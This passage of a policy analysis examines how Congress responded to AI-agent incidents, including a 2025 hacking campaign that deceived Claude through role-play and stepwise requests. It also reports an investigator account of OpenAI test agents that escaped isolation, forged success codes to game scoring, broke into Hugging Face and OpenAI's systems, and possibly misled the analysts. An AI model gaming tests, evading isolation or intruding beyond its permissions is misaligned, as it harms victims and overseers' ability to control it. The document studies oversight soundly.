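House Democrats said they would open investigations when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and place new regulatory limits on AI companies. They promised to examine the cybersecurity of companies that test models with advanced hacking abilities. A committee chair could subpoena the kind of logs that Anthropic did not give Casar.

Passing new rules will be harder. Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI, although he has announced plans for an AI "czar" and a task force. The administration may also be divided, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed the liability exemption that he said AI companies were asking for.

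Republicans planned one more hearing on the subject in the outgoing Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* page announced a 10 December session on frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The four listed witnesses came from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. As on 2 December, none came from a frontier developer or the government.

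### Three bills and the 2025 campaign

Members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and provide for model evaluations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI news publication Transformer. Some of the powers in these bills would have mattered in the GTG-1002 case.

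| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Powers most relevant to the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Obernolte and others) | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | In the July version, developers report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Proposed in the Senate | The government must approve an advanced model before its release |
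| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, which also set up channels for working with officials and outside researchers |

In December 2025, Hassan and Ernst asked when Anthropic first told the government about the campaign. A reporting duty could have settled this by creating a dated record, and it would have given Congress a particular official to question. But the FRONTIER Act's duty would have helped only if a "critical safety incident" included espionage by a customer. California's law defines the same phrase too narrowly to cover a case like GTG-1002. Congress would need a broader definition that includes serious hacking even when nobody is hurt.

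Evaluators inside Anthropic could have examined the evidence behind its attribution of the campaign to China and its estimate of the AI's share of the work. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing such evaluators, but to check claims like these they would need access to records of how customers used a model, as well as to the model itself. Most of the draft's measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

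Approval before release would probably have made less difference. CAISI already had access to Anthropic's major models under a voluntary agreement when GTG-1002 began its attacks. A test can show that a model is able to hack, but the attackers succeeded by deceiving Claude about what they were doing. The regulator under the MONITOR Act could have stopped them only by foreseeing that deception and refusing to approve the model until Anthropic had better defences against it.

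## What the episode showed about Congress's capacity to oversee AI agents

Congress's capacity to oversee AI agents depends on how quickly it reacts, what it can find out, how much technical help it has, which committees are responsible and whether they use their powers. In the 2025 case, Congress did best on speed and worst on finding out anything Anthropic had not volunteered. Ogles offered another standard when he opened the December hearing, saying that oversight helps ensure that risks are addressed "early rather than after they have created serious harm", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's transcript.

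### Speed

The House committee sent its letters 13 days after Anthropic published its report and held its hearing 34 days after publication. This was faster than the response to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which Russian spies entered federal networks through a software update, and to the AI cases that followed in 2026.

| Event | Made public | First committee request or briefing | Public hearing on the subject |
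|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds breach | 13 December 2020 | 4 days later | 72 days later |
| GTG-1002 campaign | 13 November 2025 | 13 days later | 34 days later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 16 days later | 58 days later |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in | 21 July 2026 | 13 days later | 71 days later |

The summer recess explains some of the delay in the last case. The committee may also have arranged the 2025 hearing quickly because it was already planning one on emerging technology. The hearing's broad title and the invitation to a quantum security company suggest this, though the committee has not said so.

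The hearing took place about three months after Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. The company published nothing about the campaign for roughly the first two of those months. It may have briefed members of Congress privately in that time, but no such briefing is public.

Claude could get from a first scan to a foothold in a few hours, so no legislature could intervene during such an attack. Congress needs to learn about attacks soon enough to influence how companies and agencies prepare for the next one. Three months would probably have been soon enough if members had used the hearing to establish what had gone wrong.

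### What Congress could find out for itself

No federal law appears to have required Anthropic to report the campaign. The closest candidate, the 2022 incident-reporting law, was not yet in force. It would require attacked operators in 16 sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours.

Congress had left the details of its cyber incident reporting law to CISA, which kept postponing the final rule. In September 2025, the month Anthropic detected GTG-1002, CISA planned to publish the rule in May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* (2025). A lapse in Homeland Security funding then delayed meetings with industry, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of September 2026. The rule was still pending that month, when Covington's *CISA Town Halls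 Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) advised companies to prepare for it. CISA had still not put the law into effect by early December.

So even the hacked organisations didn't have to report to CISA under this law, and CISA had no victims' reports to compare with Anthropic's account. Some victims may have had to report under other rules, such as those for banks or defence contractors, but none has spoken publicly.

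Congress had other ways to check parts of the story. The intelligence committees could ask the spy agencies in secret whether they agreed with Anthropic that China was behind the campaign, and may have done so. Any committee could also have asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to find out which agencies Anthropic had contacted and what they did next. GAO generally cannot demand a private company's files, but it has broad rights to federal agencies' records. Those records should include the date Anthropic first contacted the government, which was the first thing Hassan and Ernst had asked the White House. No such request to GAO appears to be public.

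### Staff and technical help

Members rely on committee staff to prepare hearings, and the number of House committee staff fell from 2,067 in 1978 to 1,170 in 2023, according to Petersen (2023), *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*. Most of the drop came between 1994 and 1995, when the number fell from 1,947 to 1,258. Members' personal offices stayed about the same size, and the offices of party leaders grew. Petersen's figures are approximate because they come from House telephone directories, but directory errors could hardly explain a drop that large.

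The Homeland Security Committee had 63 staff in 2023, almost the same number as in 2014. They work for both parties and also cover subjects such as border security and terrorism, so only a few can specialise in hacking, and even fewer in AI.

Congress lost its own technology advisers in the same period that it lost committee staff. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, wrote long studies of new technologies for committees until lawmakers ended its funding in 1995. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, from CSRL, an advocacy group that wants the office back, put the office's staff at more than a hundred scientists.

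GAO has since rebuilt much of that capacity. Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, 42 of them with doctorates, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). The team offers members quick consultations, sometimes within 24 hours, which can include help preparing for a hearing. It gave more than 90 in 2024. By its own assessment, GAO has substantially closed the gaps in technical support that an outside review identified in 2019.

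GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents came out on 10 September 2025, days before Anthropic detected the campaign, and listed cyberattacks among the ways criminals might misuse agents. It also shows how quickly such advice can become outdated, because it cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30 percent of software tasks by itself.

On 15 December, two days before the hearing, GAO published another *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), on the malicious use of generative AI. It explained how attackers get past safeguards by asking a model to play a role, or by leading it towards harm through small steps that each look harmless. GTG-1002 had used versions of both methods. The briefing does not mention the campaign, but a member who read it could have asked Graham which of these methods Anthropic had tested Claude against. The member could also have asked him about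 GAO's point that developers' incentives favoured performance over security.

In May 2026, eight months after Anthropic detected the campaign, GAO started a full study of AI in cyberattack and defence. According to GAO's project entry, *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, the study will cover how AI has changed attackers' abilities and what policies might help.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) published the first version of its briefing on AI agents and cyberattacks on 14 January 2026, four weeks after the hearing. CRS gave members useful questions, such as whether CAISI's voluntary testing should become compulsory, and noted that some researchers doubted Anthropic's claims. But it devoted much of the briefing to the Defense Department and made a basic error, writing that GTG-1002 had "targeted the code behind the company's Claude AI tools". The group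 used Claude Code to attack other organisations, and nobody has reported an attack on Anthropic's own code. The author probably misread the product's name. CRS left the sentence in when it updated the briefing in February, so members who relied on it could have thought that Anthropic was the victim.

Later work dealt more directly with decisions members faced. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explained the President's June order on AI security five weeks after he signed it. On 31 July the service also set out options for Congress in the government's disputes with Anthropic, as MeriTalk reported.

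Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress and those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science provide some extra expertise by placing technologists and scientists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. A fellow can explain to a member how an agent works, but will often have left by the time a bill is ready for a vote.

Some members of Congress have also practiced against an AI agent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of the Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. Their opponent was an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. By coincidence, OpenAI admitted the same day that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The exercise could teach members how fast a crisis might move, but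 it could not teach them how to obtain records from an American company.

GAO may not keep the capacity it has built. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would support 3,210 staff, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. On 30 April 2026, a House subcommittee went much further and approved a $200 million cut. *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter opposing the cut from the watchdog group POGO, said the cut would eliminate about 1,000 jobs and that the bill would also limit GAO's ability to sue agencies that withhold records. The subcommittee's vote is an early step, but the cut would shrink one of Congress's few sources of independent facts about AI.

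A lack of expertise was probably not the main cause of the thin questioning in December 2025, because the most important questions members did not ask required no technical knowledge.

### Which committees were responsible

The campaign involved a foreign spy service, an American AI product, stolen data and several federal agencies, and Congress divides those subjects among many committees. The table lists the main committees, with Petersen's 2023 staff counts for those in the House.

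| Subject | House committee (staff) | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and attacks on American networks | Homeland Security (63) | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| CAISI and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology (44) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission | Energy and Commerce (88) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
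| Export controls on chips and models | Foreign Affairs (71) | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Hacking law and the FBI | Judiciary (70) | Judiciary |
| Intelligence on foreign hackers | Intelligence (35) | Intelligence |
| Military networks | Armed Services (56) | Armed Services |

The House Oversight Committee, which had 85 staff in 2023, can investigate almost any of these subjects but has less power to write laws on them.

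This division helps explain why no single committee took up the requests made at the December hearing. Graham asked the Homeland Security subcommittees to make CAISI permanent, but the science committee has the main responsibility for CAISI's parent agency. Thanedar and Magaziner attacked the chip sales at the hearing, but it was the Foreign Affairs Committee that voted on them a month later. Requiring AI developers to report misuse could involve at least three of the committees in the table.

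Having several committees helps because one can pursue a subject that another neglects. The Oversight Committee questioned witnesses about AI break-ins in December 2026 while the Homeland Security Committee was preparing its own session. But no committee took responsibility for assembling a full account of the 2025 campaign. Chhabra and Graham testified to different chambers 15 days apart, and nobody publicly compared their testimony.

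Committees can work together when their chairs want to, as the Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China did for their joint report on Chinese models. They could have investigated GTG-1002 the same way.

### Powers that Congress did not use

There appears to be no public record of a subpoena over the 2025 campaign. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to "please confirm" his attendance, and Anthropic sent Graham instead. A subpoena would have been excessive at that stage, since the company had itself disclosed the campaign and was willing to send a witness.

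The case for a subpoena grew stronger after the hearing, which left important questions open. Even then, the committee could first have sent Anthropic a list of questions, asked to see records in confidence or interviewed Klein. A subpoena makes sense once a company has refused such requests, and there is no public sign that the committee made any.

In 2026, Representative Casar had the opposite problem, because he knew what to ask Anthropic about its own agents' break-ins but could not compel an answer. His letter to the company called for oversight hearings and "a full investigation" (Representative Casar's office, 2026). In both years, the members who could demand records were not the ones with the most precise questions.

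### The SolarWinds comparison

As with the campaign Anthropic disclosed, Congress learned of the SolarWinds breach from a private company that had no general legal duty to disclose it. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management software. About 18,000 customers received a tainted update in 2020, and the hackers chose a much smaller number of them to spy on. The security company FireEye discovered the operation while investigating a breach of its own systems, and published its findings on 13 December 2020.

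Unlike Anthropic in 2025, FireEye included technical indicators when it disclosed the SolarWinds attack. That difference affected how Congress responded, because other companies and agencies could confirm FireEye's findings, and members soon had several sources to compare.

The leaders of two House committees, Homeland Security and Oversight, also went to the government first, writing to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence on 17 December 2020. In early January 2021 federal agencies said publicly that the hackers were probably Russian. In February the White House said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Hassan and Ernst's similar questions about GTG-1002 appear to have received no public answer.

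The Senate Intelligence Committee held its hearing on 23 February 2021. The chief executives of SolarWinds, FireEye and the security company CrowdStrike testified, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Amazon declined to send anyone, and senators publicly criticised it for that. Two House committees held a joint hearing three days later. On 18 March, the Senate Homeland Security Committee questioned officials from CISA, the FBI and the White House budget office. By contrast, no federal official testified at the House hearing on GTG-1002 or at the later hearings in June and December 2026.

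Smith and other witnesses supported some form of compulsory reporting, and several bills followed in 2021. Senators first proposed a 24-hour deadline, and a later bill allowed 72 hours. A ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May added support, so SolarWinds was not the only cause of the law that followed. Congress left the reporting rules out of the annual defence bill in December 2021 but passed them in a spending act that President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, 15 months after FireEye's disclosure.

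Congress had not passed a reporting law a year after the SolarWinds disclosure either, so the lack of one by early December 2026 is weak evidence that it handled GTG-1002 badly. What members had learned after a year is a better comparison. In the SolarWinds case, they knew how many federal agencies the hackers had entered and had questioned the officials in charge, and GAO was about to publish a review of the federal response. A year after Anthropic's report, the public still did not know which agency the company had called.

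SolarWinds was a far more serious breach for the US government, which explains some of this difference. The hackers read email at the Treasury and the Department of Justice, whereas nobody has publicly identified an American agency that GTG-1002 entered. Members could reasonably spend less time on the GTG-1002 campaign.

The reporting law also gives some support to those who doubt that legislation is a quick remedy. More than four and a half years after Biden signed it, companies still did not have to comply. If Congress passed a law on AI incidents in 2027 and left the details to an agency in the same way, companies might not have to comply until the 2030s.

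### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The government's Cyber Safety Review Board could have investigated the 2025 campaign, but the Trump administration had dismissed its members. Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, in response to the SolarWinds hack. It brought together experts from federal agencies and private companies to establish how major breaches had happened and recommend improvements. It could not issue subpoenas, and it never published the review of SolarWinds that Biden's order had called for. Its first report, in 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

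Its 2024 report on Microsoft shows how such a board can help Congress. Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's cloud email service and read senior American officials' messages. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and listed the company's mistakes. In June 2024 the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Smith about the findings, and he accepted responsibility for all of them. When the same committee questioned Graham eighteen months later, it had only Anthropic's account of its own safeguards.

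In January 2025 the acting Homeland Security Secretary, Benjamin Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against at least nine American telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* argued that the decision derailed the investigation.

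Four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board in May 2025. Senator Warner's office (2025) said the board had played "a vital role" in reviewing incidents. It is unclear whether the administration has since appointed a new board, and no federal body appears to have published an independent review of the GTG-1002 campaign.

A working Cyber Safety Review Board would not have finished a report before the December hearing, since its Microsoft review took more than seven months. It might have finished one by the summer of 2026, when Congress was trying to understand a new set of AI break-ins. The board would have depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, but Anthropic had publicly said it was willing to share information, so refusing would have been awkward.

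### METR's investigation of the OpenAI break-in

The Hugging Face case did get an outside investigation, which OpenAI arranged with METR. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented their findings on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Congress had taken almost as long, 34 days, to hold its hearing after Anthropic's disclosure.

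OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They worked out from this evidence that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate through a system for installing software. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

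They could also partly explain why the agents did this. The test contained many tasks that could not be completed as instructed, and agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours some had worked out how to generate the codes that served as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Members of Congress never obtained such detailed evidence about Claude's behaviour in the GTG-1002 campaign, since they had asked for testimony and only Anthropic had the records.

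The investigators got better access because they pushed for it. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, and they substantially revised their report. A committee that accepts a company's first answer misses the chance to revise its findings with fuller records.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigators did not assess its safeguards, its planned repairs or the full extent of the damage. They also left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Those are among the first things a regulator or a victim would want to know. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said it had made no important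 cuts beyond those they noted.

METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of their decisions in drafting the report, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

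A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law to compel it after serious incidents if companies would not agree. The board can issue subpoenas, and an airline cannot choose the board's questions.

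METR had wanted to go further than OpenAI allowed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described METR's proposal to trace misbehaviour back to the agent's training and test whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it proposed a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

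Congress could adopt that sequence without hiring hundreds of engineers. It could require developers to admit qualified investigators after a serious incident, let them choose the questions, and have them report to both a committee and the public. Making the system compulsory would also ease the worry that Wijk and colleagues described, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting investigators. In a case like GTG-1002, investigators would also need customers' account records, so the law would have to protect the privacy of innocent users.

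### Two readings of the response

On a favourable reading, Congress reacted quickly and was right not to rush into new rules. The committee put an Anthropic executive under oath in just over a month. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* described the campaign as "discussed in depth" at the hearing, which seems overstated given that only four of the 47 questions were about it. The case for waiting was that the known damage was limited to a handful of intrusions and much about the campaign was still in dispute.

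Events in 2026 strengthen the case for waiting. A law drafted in December 2025 would probably have dealt with hostile customers, because that was the only kind of case members had seen. It might not have covered agents that escaped from a developer's own tests. The bills of late 2026 are broader, partly because members had more cases to learn from.

On the critical reading, Congress depended on Anthropic's goodwill and then failed to follow through. Anthropic decided when members would learn of the campaign, which facts they would start with and who would answer their questions. In their letters, members relied on the company's account, and none of the written questions printed with the hearing was about how the attack happened.

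The favourable reading is right about speed and at least defensible about legislation, but it does not explain why members failed to establish simple facts. The need for better evidence is a good reason to delay a law, but it is also a reason to collect that evidence, and Congress did little of that between the hearing and the break-ins of July 2026.

Voluntary disclosure was also a less reliable source of information for Congress than it had seemed, because companies may not know about an incident or may delay reporting it. Anthropic took about three months to notice a break-in by its own model in April 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose the RubyGems incident before outsiders found it.

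By Ogles's own standard, the committee looked at the risk early but did little to address it. Some remedies would need money or a new law, but others would need neither. For example, a committee could have sent Anthropic a one-page letter asking for the date it first called the government.
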